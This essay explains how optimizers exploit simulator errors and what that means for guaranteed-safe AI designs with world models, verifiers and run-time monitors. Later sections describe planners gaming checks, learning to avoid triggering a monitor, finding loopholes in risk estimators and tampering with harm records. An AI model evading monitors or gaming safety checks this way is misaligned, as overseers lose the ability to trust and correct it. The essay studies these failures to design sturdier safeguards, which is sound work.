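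The engineer shouldn't then use the second monitor to choose a plan from this population. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 5,100 would be exploits, and the second monitor would miss about 250 of them, so the best plan to pass would almost certainly be an exploit. The monitor's alarms are a reason to stop the search and find the fault. Tests on a real robot are especially worth saving for this purpose, since they don't depend on the simulator's equations and are too slow to score thousands of candidates anyway.

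## Would a better simulator or stricter checks close the gap?

A monitor leaves a simulator's errors in place and is meant to flag plans that exploit them. Engineers can also remove errors from the simulator, rerun the winning plan more accurately, or calculate bounds that hold for every plan. In principle, such bounds can stop an optimizer from benefiting from numerical error, but they are practical only for fairly short and simple motions. Model-form error is harder to address because most of these remedies assume the simulator's equations are correct.

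### Building the law into the simulator

If a simulator can't break a conservation law, no plan can benefit from breaking it. Hamiltonian neural networks apply this idea to learned world models. The network learns a single function H(q, p), which stands for the energy of a system with positions q and momenta p, and the program derives the motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along this motion, H changes at the rate

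(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

so it stays constant even if the training went badly. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts such built-in laws, known as hard constraints, with soft constraints, which only penalize violations during training.

However, the network conserves its own H, which is only an estimate of the true energy. Suppose H overstates the energy of a crouching pose by 5 joules. A robot that starts in that crouch will come out of it with 5 joules too much kinetic energy, and a check on H won't detect the error. The robot can't repeat the gain, because it loses the same 5 joules when it returns to the crouch. The design therefore rules out gains that grow without limit but allows one-off gains. Because the program computes the motion in finite steps, it also needs an integrator that conserves H.

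### What an integrator can't preserve

Besides energy and momentum, mechanics preserves area on a plot of one moving part's position against its momentum. If a group of slightly different starting states fills a small patch of the plot, the patch may stretch and bend as the states move, but its area never changes. An integrator that preserves this area, or its equivalent for several moving parts, is called symplectic.

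A theorem that mathematicians trace to Ge and Marsden's *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988) limits how many of these properties an integrator can have at once. Cortés's *Energy conserving nonholonomic integrators* gives two conditions for it. The system must have no conserved quantities beyond its energy, the momenta that come from its symmetries, and combinations of these, and the integrator must respect the same symmetries. An integrator that then preserves energy, momentum and the symplectic property must produce the exact motion, except perhaps for the timing. Nobody can compute the exact motion of most systems, so in practice such an integrator with fixed steps cannot preserve all three.

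With a single moving part, an integrator that preserves energy keeps each state on a curve of constant energy. The thin band between two neighbouring curves, with energies E and E + dE, is narrow where the state moves quickly and wide where it moves slowly. The stretch of band that the exact motion covers in a time dt always has area dE·dt. An integrator that also preserves area must therefore preserve the time between any two states on the same curve. If one state was a tenth of a second ahead of another before the step, it is still a tenth of a second ahead afterwards. So every state on the curve advances by the same amount of time, which may differ from the step length h. *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators* proves this case formally.

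The midpoint rule does this to a mass on a spring. It preserves both area and energy, so the mass follows the right path but moves too slowly. For systems with more moving parts, the argument relies on the fact that a symplectic integrator behaves like the exact motion of a slightly different system with its own energy function. *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) explains that if the integrator also conserves the real energy, and no other independent quantity is conserved, the two energy functions must coincide.

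The theorem doesn't imply that the remaining error is large. For the mass on a spring, symplectic Euler exactly conserves

½(v² + ω²q² − hω²qv)

per unit of mass. The first two terms are the true energy. The third is never more than hω/2 times the true energy, so with hω = 0.1 the energy stays within about 5% of a fixed value forever. An optimizer could start a motion when the energy is lowest and release it when the energy is highest, for a gain of about 10%, but waiting longer would gain nothing more. Forward Euler gives away 64% in the first 50 steps and then continues. Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel, in *On energy conservation of the simplified Takahashi–Imada method*, state the general result: with small enough steps, a symplectic integrator conserves a modified energy, apart from exponentially small terms.

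An integrator that conserves the true energy exactly still makes other errors, often in the timing or, as with the simulated planet whose ellipse slowly rotated, in the shape of the path. Whether an optimizer can use an error depends on the score. Extra energy helps in a jumping contest, while a timing error could help a robot pass through a swinging gate.

Some mathematicians try to get around the theorem by letting the step length vary, so that the program can choose each step to conserve energy. *Adaptive Hamiltonian Variational Integrators and Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2017) points out that such methods are symplectic only in a broader sense that treats time as another coordinate. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that the theorem still applies, because a variable-step method can be rewritten as a fixed-step method in the space that includes time.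 Cortés also notes that the equations for the next step may have no solution, or may put the next moment before the current one. An optimizer can also exploit an automatic step length, as Cheney's soft robots did.

All these results concern systems without motors or friction, and the smooth theory doesn't cover impacts. A better integrator would have stopped Sims's twitching swimmers but not his jumpers, whose free energy came from the collision code.

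### Correctors that hide errors

Programmers can also correct each state a simulator produces so that the budgets balance. Several climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for climate models, work this way. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), for example, the emulator restores its energy balance by adding the same amount to the temperature everywhere.

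Rescaling energy to correct the total can leave local errors in place. Suppose a simulated robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy, 10 of them in its foot, and a contact bug adds 5 joules to the foot. A corrector that scales every part's energy by 100/105 restores the total, but the foot still has 14.3 joules, and the rest of the body has lost 4.3. If the score depends on how hard the foot kicks a ball, the optimizer can still exploit the bug even though the energy residual is zero.

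Correctors can also make the underlying model worse. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe how this happened to CAMulator. After each prediction, a corrector multiplied the rain and snow everywhere by one factor, chosen so that the atmosphere's water budget balanced. If P is the predicted precipitation at each place and Q is the global total that the budget requires, the corrected field is

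C(P) = Q · P / total(P)

Doubling P also doubles its total, so C(P) doesn't change. Because the training score used only the corrected field, the network could predict any total precipitation without affecting its score.

Over 18 passes through the training data, the network's own global precipitation fell from 4% too low to almost 20% too low, and the necessary correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The water budget still balanced to machine precision at every step, and the error in the corrected total shrank from 1.7% to 0.5%. Chapman and colleagues didn't establish why the network's precipitation fell. One possibility is that training on squared errors favours underprediction when the location of heavy rain is hard to predict.

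They then tested two remedies, alone and together. The first was to score the uncorrected prediction, and the second was to add a penalty on (r − 1)², where r is the correction factor. The table shows the average correction each version needed, except for the version that drifted, where it shows the peak range.

| Training score uses | No penalty | Penalty on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected precipitation | 60–70% | 0.5% |
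| Uncorrected precipitation | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Each version ran only once, so the differences among the three small numbers mean little. The large number is convincing because two longer runs with the same setup had also drifted. Putting the imbalance into the training score stopped the drift, which counts against a blanket rule that checks should stay out of the score. A small correction is weaker evidence once training has rewarded it, but the network's precipitation also returned towards the level of the original climate model. Chapman and colleagues didn't measure whether the network's uncorrected forecasts became more accurate. Their final version also kept the corrector for the output. They trace this combination of hard and soft constraints to work by Beucler and colleagues in 2021.

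Exact conservation doesn't necessarily make forecasts much more accurate. In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ACE2, an emulator that corrects its predictions in a similar way. The corrector reduced the drift in dry-air pressure from as much as 1,332 pascals to 0.06 and eliminated negative precipitation values, which had made up a third of the total. Yet it improved temperature forecasts for the next day by only about 1%, and it increased the error in precipitation forecasts over ten days by 2.5%.

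The team also further trained copies of the released ACE2 model, some with the corrector and some without, then made forecasts with the corrector switched off. After one day, the copies trained with the corrector had 60% more precipitation error than the others. After ten days, they were 13% more accurate on precipitation, though worse on temperature. The team had predicted that the precipitation gap would widen over longer forecasts. Correctors therefore change what a model learns, but not always for the worse. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three training runs of each kind.

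### Rerunning the winner

A stricter check would test the full equations of motion. For the floating robot with 20 degrees of freedom, these give 20 conditions at every moment, while the conservation laws give seven. The check would also have to test the motion between the simulator's steps, because at the steps it might only confirm that the program followed its own update rule. The path between steps is an approximation, so the check would need a tolerance.

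It is often simpler to run the winning plan again with shorter steps. Suppose the twitching robot jumps 180 cm with 10-millisecond steps, 135 cm with 5-millisecond steps and 112.5 cm with 2.5-millisecond steps. Each halving of the step removes half of the remaining error, so the height should approach 90 cm as the steps get shorter. If a sound plan gives 100, 99.5 and 99.25 cm with the same steps, its height should approach 99 cm, and the engineer can tell that its robot is the better one to build.

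Rechecking plans with a finer simulator takes little extra compute, because only the best few need it. Rerunning the top ten of 10,000 plans with time steps one-sixteenth as long takes as much compute as 160 ordinary runs, or 1.6% of the search. But if all ten fail and the engineer keeps going down the list, the finer simulator becomes another filter, and the plan that finally passes may exploit one of that simulator's remaining errors.

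When a simulation of chaotic motion is rerun with a shorter time step, even a sound plan can end differently, as about half of the three-star systems did in Portegies Zwart and Boekholt's comparison. A failed rerun therefore doesn't prove that the plan exploited the simulator. But an engineer who wants a robot to repeat a jump reliably still has reason to reject a plan whose success depends on the fifth decimal place.

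Shorter time steps reduce only numerical error. If the program gives the floor twice its real grip, every rerun will have the same extra grip. Shorter steps also won't prevent box surfing, because the simulation's rules allow agents to push themselves through the air.

A second physics engine might not share these errors, but comparing engines is difficult. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) considered and rejected this way of finding bugs. Engines model materials differently, and some integration methods lose energy that others conserve, so two engines can disagree when neither has a bug. They can also agree because they make the same mistake. The engine Brax handled contact only at the end of each time step, even if two objects had touched earlier. Its developers called this "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". An exploit that relies on late contact might therefore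 work in several engines.

### Bounds that hold for every plan

All of these checks estimate the numerical error. Validated integration, which grew out of Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic in the 1960s, gives a proven limit on it. The program keeps an interval for each position or speed that is guaranteed to contain the exact value, instead of a single number.

Take a toy boat coasting through water, whose deceleration in m/s² equals the square of its speed in m/s:

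dv/dt = −v²

The boat's starting speed is between 1.00 and 1.01 m/s, and we want its speed after 0.1 seconds. The program first needs a range that the speed can't leave during the step. It tries 0.89 to 1.01. Within that range, the deceleration is at most 1.01², or about 1.02, so the boat loses at most 0.103 m/s and can't get below 0.897. Since it can't speed up either, the range is valid.

Taylor's theorem then gives the speed at the end of the step as

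v₀ − h·v₀² + h²·u³

where v₀ is the starting speed, h is 0.1, and u is some speed within the range. The program doesn't know u, so it uses the whole range. The first two terms together lie between 0.9000 and 0.9080, and the last lies between 0.0070 and 0.0104. With the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up, the final speed is between 0.9070 and 0.9184 m/s. The exact answers run from 0.9091 to 0.9173, comfortably inside. The next step starts from the new interval.

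An optimizer can safely use such bounds in its score. If it scores each plan by the lowest jump in the plan's interval, a plan that scores 95 cm produces a jump of at least 95 cm in the exact solution, however many plans the search has tried. Optimization can't turn numerical error into a gain, even though the check is fully part of the score. If the twitching robot's interval ran from 80 to 185 cm and the sound robot's from 98 to 101 cm, the sound robot would win with a score of 98 cm against 80 cm. The guarantee assumes that the interval program has no bugs.

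However, the intervals widen. Some of the widening is real, because nearby exact solutions can move apart. If a one-metre pole with a weight on top stands almost upright with nobody balancing it, an uncertainty of a millionth of a radian grows to a full radian in under five seconds. Uncertainty also grows exponentially in chaotic motion, so extra digits keep the intervals narrow for only a little longer.

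Other widening comes from the method. As a mass on a spring swings, a square of possible states rotates in the plot of position and suitably scaled velocity without changing size. After every step, a simple program encloses the rotated square in a slightly larger upright one. With hω = 0.1, the sides grow by 9.5% per step, or about 300-fold in one full swing. Better programs rotate the enclosing square with the motion, which avoids most of this growth.

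Contact is worse because, if the interval for a foot's position includes both hitting and missing the edge of a stair, the program has to follow both cases or merge them into one very wide interval. Twenty such uncertain contacts could produce over a million combinations. An optimizer that scores plans by their lower bounds will therefore avoid contact and long, delicate motions, even where these would work. The method suits a short satellite manoeuvre better than a robot running over rubble.

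### Finding bugs before the search

Fixing a simulator bug before the search starts removes it for every plan without penalizing sound plans. Xiao and colleagues built PHYFU to find such bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and looking for wrong behaviour. They tested Brax, Nimble, Taichi and Warp, each on bouncing balls and one other scene, such as a robot arm or a chain of rods.

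The hard part of testing a simulator is knowing when its answer is wrong. PHYFU's main rule is that two distinct initial states must not lead to the same final state under the same outside forces. It reports an error if two runs start far enough apart but end almost identically. A second rule covers the gradients that these simulators compute to help an optimizer improve a plan. PHYFU changes a starting state slightly and then follows the gradients, which should bring the final state back to where it was.

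The first rule applies only to motion without friction or chaos. Suppose friction slows sliding blocks by 2 m/s². A block that starts at 2 m/s stops after one metre, and a block that starts 75 cm further along at 1 m/s stops in the same place. A correct simulator would therefore break the rule, so the rule can't be used to test the friction that lets a robot walk. It also can't detect errors that keep different motions different, such as setting gravity to half its proper strength, because distinct starts would still lead to distinct ends.

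In about 192 hours of computing, 5,932 of 80,000 inputs triggered errors under one rule or the other. Xiao and colleagues regard 341 of these as possible false alarms, because they fitted no clear pattern of error. The team set the thresholds, which are another kind of tolerance, by trying values and inspecting the results. Many of the inputs that triggered errors probably share a cause. With the developers' help, the team had traced seven bugs by the time of publication, and the developers had fixed two of them.

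An optimizer could exploit one of the bugs. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. A momentum check would catch this, but a robot designer who knew about the bug could just fix the collision code. Other bugs affected only gradients. In Taichi, for example, the simulated motion was correct, but the compiler generated wrong gradient code. That could send a search in the wrong direction without making any plan's score wrong.

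Fuzzing works better when it is a search. PHYFU gave priority to starting states unlike those that had already passed, which typically raised the number of errors it found by 30 to 40%. This is still a weak search compared with an optimizer's search for high scores. If one input in 100,000 triggers a bug, 10,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. An optimizer can reach it through small improvements if each step towards the bug raises the score. One way to make the test harder would be to run the same optimizer with the residual as its score, so that it looks for the largest violations before anyone uses it to find a useful plan.

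### Adding noise

Some exploits work only under precise conditions, and noise can make them unprofitable without anyone having to find them. Suppose a contact bug lets a robot jump 180 cm if its foot lands within a particular one-millimetre strip, and the same plan otherwise reaches 90 cm. A sound plan reaches 100 cm either way. If random variation of about a centimetre affects where the foot lands, it hits the strip only 4% of the time. The exploit then averages

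0.04 × 180 + 0.96 × 90 = 93.6 cm

and the sound plan wins. With variation of only a millimetre, the foot hits the strip 38% of the time, and the exploit still wins with about 124 cm.

Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in the 1990s, turned this into a method he called minimal simulation. The designer models only the features of the world that the behaviour needs and varies everything else randomly between trials. A controller that depends on an accidental detail of the simulator then fails when that detail changes.

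David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber added noise to a learned world model to make it harder to exploit. They trained a neural network to predict a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs, and then trained a player entirely inside the network's predictions. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the player found movements that stopped the monsters from ever firing or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither works in the real game. The player had access to the network's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore made the predictions more random. Players trained this way did better in the real game, until the randomness made the task too hard to learn.

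Noise increases computing time, because each plan must be run several times to estimate its average score. It also penalizes sound plans that need precision, such as threading a needle. Most importantly, it doesn't prevent faults that agents can exploit under a wide range of conditions. For example, agents that can push themselves through the air can surf on boxes whatever the friction or the starting position.

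An optimizer can even use noise. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate steadily. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score had rewarded any output, including noise, to give evolution an easy place to start. In a simulator, random pushes meant to disrupt exploits could likewise become a source of energy for a design that captures the pushes that help it.

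### Correct solutions to the wrong equations

A simulator that has no bugs and solves its equations perfectly can still be wrong about the world. Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson (2025) constructed objects that show how in *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks*. Many robot simulators treat hard objects as perfectly rigid. Apart from surface properties such as friction, they need only an object's outer shape and ten numbers, which give its mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation about different axes. Real objects bend slightly on impact, in ways that depend on what is inside them.

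The team started with an ordinary object and let an optimizer rearrange its interior. The optimizer could leave cavities and vary the stiffness and density from place to place, but the stiffness had to stay between that of a hard plastic and that of tungsten carbide. The goal was to make the object move as differently as possible from the original in a simulator that models bending. A penalty kept the ten numbers close to their original values, so that a rigid-body simulator would treat the two objects as practically the same.

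The small differences at impact had large effects. An ordinary toy rabbit bounced into a bin, but more of the altered version's energy went into spinning, and it travelled less far and bounced off the rim. A stack of ordinary blocks stayed standing after a collision that knocked over a stack of altered ones. A bat with an altered interior sent a ball in a noticeably different direction. The penalty was quadratic, so it left small mismatches. For instance, the bat's resistance to spinning about its long axis ended up 13% too high, although most of the other numbers matched almost exactly.

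None of the numerical remedies would reveal the problem. The rigid-body trajectory conserves the quantities it should, a shorter step gives the same answer, and a validated integrator would prove tight bounds on a motion that is wrong. A second rigid-body engine would probably agree as well. Bounds can cover some uncertainty if the designer enters a quantity such as friction as a range instead of a single value, but they don't cover an effect that the equations leave out.

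The experiments took place entirely in simulation, with one trajectory at a time and no random variation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't know how often such objects arise by accident, how hard they would be to make, or whether a material exists for every chosen combination of properties.

Their optimizer also searched for disagreement between two simulators, which an ordinary design search doesn't do. If a designer scores objects in a rigid-body simulator, two interiors with the same ten numbers get the same score, so the search doesn't favour the misleading one. Selection favours a model-form error only when the plan can change the size of the error and a larger error improves the score. A search over the shape of a robot's foot could meet both conditions, because a thin, springy foot that bends badly in reality might score very well in a simulator that treats it as rigid. An engineer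 could check by simulating the winning foot with bending included, or by building one and dropping it on the floor.

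## What does this imply for AI designs that prove plans safe against a world model?

Proving a plan safe has the same limitation as solving a simulator's equations exactly, because neither can correct an equation that is wrong about the world. Guaranteed-safe (GS) AI, a family of designs in which an AI's plans take effect only if they come with a proof of safety or a calculated limit on the risk, has this limitation. An optimizer that searches for plans with valid proofs can still find one that relies on an error in the world model.

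In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to several existing lines of research. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI, since testers may miss a failure that users or attackers later find. For example, they note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

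### What the proof covers

A GS design has three components. A world model predicts what a plan will do, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the plan against the specification in the world model. If M is the world model and φ the specification, the strongest kind of proof shows that

every trajectory that M allows for the plan satisfies φ

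M may allow many trajectories for one plan, because a designer can leave open whatever the model can't predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which is hard to model accurately in a form that people can inspect. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in a stated range. If it can't find a complete proof, it may calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A verifier is sound if every plan it approves satisfies the specification in the model, or violates it with a probability no higher than the stated limit. The AI that proposes the plans can remain a black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval.

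The proof is always relative to the world model M, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length how M could be wrong. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 includes neural networks that simulate the world without anyone understanding how, like the one Ha and Schmidhuber trained on Doom. Level 3 models describe causes and probabilities in a form that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Models learned from data are a particular concern, since many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations.

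They also explain how model error should weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.01% and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. The formula is correct if ε applies to the plan the system will carry out. An engineer who measures ε on ordinary plans may get a figure far too low for the plan an optimizer selects, just as the average error of Sims's simulator on typical motion was a poor guide to its error on the winning swimmers.

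Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that if a specification uses an easily measured stand-in for harm, the stand-in may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI optimizes for the stand-in. The specification may therefore have to be highly accurate when the AI plans well, and so may the model that predicts whether a plan will meet it.

### A valid proof of an unsafe plan

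For example, a 50 kg warehouse robot might have a top speed of 4 m/s. Its sensors reliably detect a person 1.1 metres ahead, so the specification requires that it can always stop within 1.1 metres. In the world model, the robot brakes at 8 m/s² on every floor. This is correct for concrete, but the painted floor of the loading bay allows only 4 m/s².

The planner looks for the quickest delivery. One route runs for 80 metres through the loading bay, which takes 20 seconds at top speed, and the other runs for 92 metres over concrete, which takes 23. The planner proposes the loading bay. A robot that travels at speed v and brakes at b needs a distance of

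v²/(2b)

to stop. In the model this is 16/16 = 1 metre, so the verifier proves that the plan meets the specification, and the proof contains no mistake. On the real floor the robot needs 2 metres. If someone steps out 1.1 metres ahead, it hits them at 2.7 m/s.

With the right figure for the paint, the robot would have to cross the loading bay at just under 3 m/s. That would take 27 seconds, and the concrete route would score better. The plan scores best only because of an error in the world model, so the plan is an exploit.

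An invariant check wouldn't flag it. When the simulated robot brakes, it loses

½ × 50 × 4² = 400 joules

of kinetic energy. The simulated floor pushes back with 50 × 8 = 400 newtons over one metre, which accounts for all 400 joules. Momentum balances too, because 400 newtons for half a second removes exactly the robot's 200 newton-seconds. The fault is a model-form error, so validated integration would only confirm the wrong stopping distance.

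If the world model is a simulator program instead of a set of equations, the proof can also rely on the simulator's numerical errors. A sound verifier could correctly prove that one of Sims's twitching swimmers would cross a pool in his first simulator. An invariant check is more useful here because it could flag the free energy that the proof relies on.

### Where an invariant check fits

Engineers can use the conservation-law check to validate the world model on test motions before planning starts. They can also use it to screen each plan the verifier has approved, or send the residuals to the planner so it can revise its proposals. Only validation keeps the planner from adapting to the check, and it covers only the motions the engineers thought to test.

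A pass or a failure means something different for each tool:

| | Verifier | Invariant check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The plan meets the specification in the model | No measured violation on this trajectory |
| Failure | The plan is unsafe in the model, or a proof was too hard to find | The model or the check is wrong on this trajectory |

The verifier proves that a plan is safe in the model, but passing the invariant check is only evidence that the model is accurate for that plan. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong about a plan, and the check would flag half of such errors. A pass lowers the chance to 5.3%. If the planner has learned to avoid every error that the check can flag, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. Even without such learning, a pass is no evidence against a fault like the robot's grip, which violates no conservation law.

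In some models, a verifier can prove a conservation law for all motions at once. For a pendulum with air resistance, energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = −c·v²

where v is its speed and c is a positive number that sets the resistance. The right-hand side is never positive, so energy can't rise from any state, and a pendulum that starts with little energy can't swing high. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a Lyapunov function. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme document from a British research funder, describes training neural networks to find such functions for systems that are too complicated for people to analyse by hand. Finding one may be difficult, but a small trusted program can check it far more cheaply.

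This kind of proof covers every trajectory and has no tolerance for an optimizer to exploit. It also makes the energy check on individual plans redundant, since exact solutions of the equations always pass. But it can't show that the model has the right value of c.

### Retrying until everything passes

A planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes both tests is optimizing against both, even if it learns nothing between attempts. Suppose again that 1% of proposals are exploits and that the invariant check misses 5% of them. Suppose also that every exploit has a valid proof in the world model. Then 0.05% of all proposals are exploits that pass everything. If s is the share of proposals that are good plans and pass everything, the first plan to pass is an exploit with probability

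0.0005/(s + 0.0005)

| Good plans that pass | Average number of attempts | Chance that the accepted plan is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 667 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1,667 | 83% |
| None | 2,000 | 100% |

When the user picked the best plan from a search, searching more plans raised the risk, which reached 99.3% with 10,000 plans. Here the risk comes from the difficulty of the task, and a long run of failures is a sign that the task is hard. If a warehouse manager demands delivery in 21 seconds, the concrete route is too slow, so only the plan through the loading bay can pass. A planner that keeps searching will eventually propose it.

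The two tests don't hold up equally well under this pressure. A sound verifier will reject every plan that is unsafe in the model, no matter how many attempts the AI makes. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with Dalrymple, who was then running a GS AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He says that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than feedback from tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. This argument is strong when the proof is about a computer program. For a robot, the unsafe plans that pass will be those for which the model or the specification is wrong.

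### Proving safety in many models

One response is to require a plan to be safe in every model in a set. The robot's designers might include every braking deceleration from 3 to 8 m/s². To stop within 1.1 metres in the worst of these models, the robot can't exceed

√(2 × 3 × 1.1) ≈ 2.6 m/s

The planner would still choose the loading bay, but the delivery would now take 31 seconds. On the real paint, the robot would stop in about 0.8 metres. It would be safe, but eight seconds slower than a robot that took the concrete route at full speed.

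If the real floor is in the set, a longer search can't make the approved plan less safe, just as it couldn't when the optimizer scored each jump by a proven lower limit. A puddle that limited the robot's braking to 2 m/s² would be outside the set, and at 2.6 m/s the robot would need almost 1.7 metres to stop on it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use data to decide which models to include. They compare the models, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee goes by its most pessimistic member, it can't underestimate the risk. In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so their method drops the least plausible. It gives each theory a starting probability and updates this as data arrive. A theory then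 stays on the committee if

its probability ≥ α × (its own probability + the probabilities of all likelier theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Take four theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

With α at 0.05, the probability threshold is 4.9% for theory C, which meets it, and 5% for D, which doesn't and is dropped. The cautious estimate of the risk is therefore 30%, the highest prediction among A, B and C. The weighted average of all four predictions is 4.3%. A designer who accepts risks of up to 10% would allow the action if they used the average but reject it if they used the cautious estimate.

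The guarantee depends on P*, the starting probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate. This holds for all times and actions together, so a planner can't weaken the guarantee by trying 10,000 actions. Of all the guarantees in these designs, this one addresses the worry about optimization most directly, because the check can affect the choice of plan without becoming less reliable.

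The method is also cautious where an optimizer is likely to find errors. A robot that has only driven on concrete has no data to distinguish a theory in which paint grips as well as concrete from one in which it grips half as well. The ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, so the method still considers the pessimistic theory if its starting probability was high enough. Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI that might tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records will show it, and the data can't distinguish them while the records are accurate. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the AI could avoid ever tampering.

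The method's drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions, each with its own set of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned a reward. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

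The 1,024 possible lists were all equally likely at the start. To guarantee the estimate with 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is close to zero, where the method is most cautious. A world model for a warehouse would have far more than 1,024 versions, and the guarantee would require the true one to be among them with a starting probability above zero.

A computer can calculate the probabilities of 1,024 theories exactly, but for a realistic set it would have to estimate them, probably with a neural network. An optimizer could then search for actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to ensure that the planner "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator." The theorem covers the exact calculation, and nobody has proved the same result for an estimate that an optimizer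 is searching against.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Designers can also compare the model with reality during the run. In Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, the main example is a controller that keeps a water tank from overflowing. The controller sets the net flow f into the tank, between −1 and 1 litres per second, and gets to adjust it again within ε seconds. If x is the current level and m the maximum, it has to choose

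f ≤ (m − x)/ε

A proof shows that the tank will never overflow or run below empty, provided the level changes as the model predicts. After each interval of length t, a monitor therefore checks the new reading:

x_new = x + f·t

Suppose a tank holds at most 10 litres and contains 9. Every two seconds the controller sets the inflow, up to half a litre per second. If it chooses 0.4, the level should be 9.8 litres after two seconds. A reading of 9.9 triggers the alarm even though the tank hasn't overflowed, because the level doesn't match the model's prediction and the proof therefore no longer applies to this tank. The monitor then hands control to a simpler fallback that has its own proof.

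ModelPlex derives these conditions from the model automatically. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings satisfies them, its measured states have been safe. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the controller's executable program and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment matches the model, and their monitors check this as the robot runs.

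Unlike an invariant check, ModelPlex compares the model with real events, so it can detect a slippery floor even when energy and momentum balance perfectly in the simulation. But the tank's monitor requires an exact match, and real sensors are noisy, so a practical version would have to bring back a tolerance for error in the readings.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. The robot gets no evidence about the paint until it brakes hard, and if it first brakes hard because someone has stepped out, the alarm comes too late. The designers could make it brake hard for a moment whenever the floor changes. On entering the loading bay, it would find that it was slowing at 4 m/s² instead of 8 and keep braking until it reached a safe speed. This would take about a quarter of a second and 90 centimetres. Until then, it still couldn't stop in time for a person who appeared 1.1 metres ahead.

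Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the fallback is guaranteed to work only if reality departs from the model by no more than a known amount. Without such a limit, they write, "safety guarantees are impossible." The robot's designers would need to know the weakest braking it could have, such as 3 m/s². But if they knew that, they could have planned for the worst case from the start. The monitor still saves time, because the robot can drive at full speed on concrete and slow down only where the floor turns out to be slippery.

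Dalrymple and colleagues include run-time monitoring in their proposal. They point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest approving plans for a limited time and verifying again before the system continues. In the formula for model error, shortening a plan from 1,000 steps to 10 would raise the probability of safety from 90% to 99.9%, but the machine must then be able to reach a safe state within those 10 steps.

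A run-time monitor can also lose its value if its alarms affect the planner's score. Each fallback delays the delivery, so a planner that learns from past deliveries will favour plans that cause few fallbacks. It might choose better-understood floors, as the designers would hope. It might also learn to cross the loading bay without braking hard, so that the monitor never measures the grip.

### Limiting attempts and feedback

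The designers could limit the planner to 20 attempts and let it fail if none succeeds. If half of its proposals are good plans, it will almost certainly find one within that limit. If no good plan exists, the limit cuts the chance of accepting an exploit from 100% to about 1%, using the figures above. The user then learns that the planner couldn't find a plan, which is the right outcome if the deadline was impossible.

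These designs could also accept the first plan that is good enough instead of the best one. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimizing after that. This removes the optimization pressure on the specification, but a planner that is also scored on speed will keep looking for faster plans, and some of these may depend on errors in the model.

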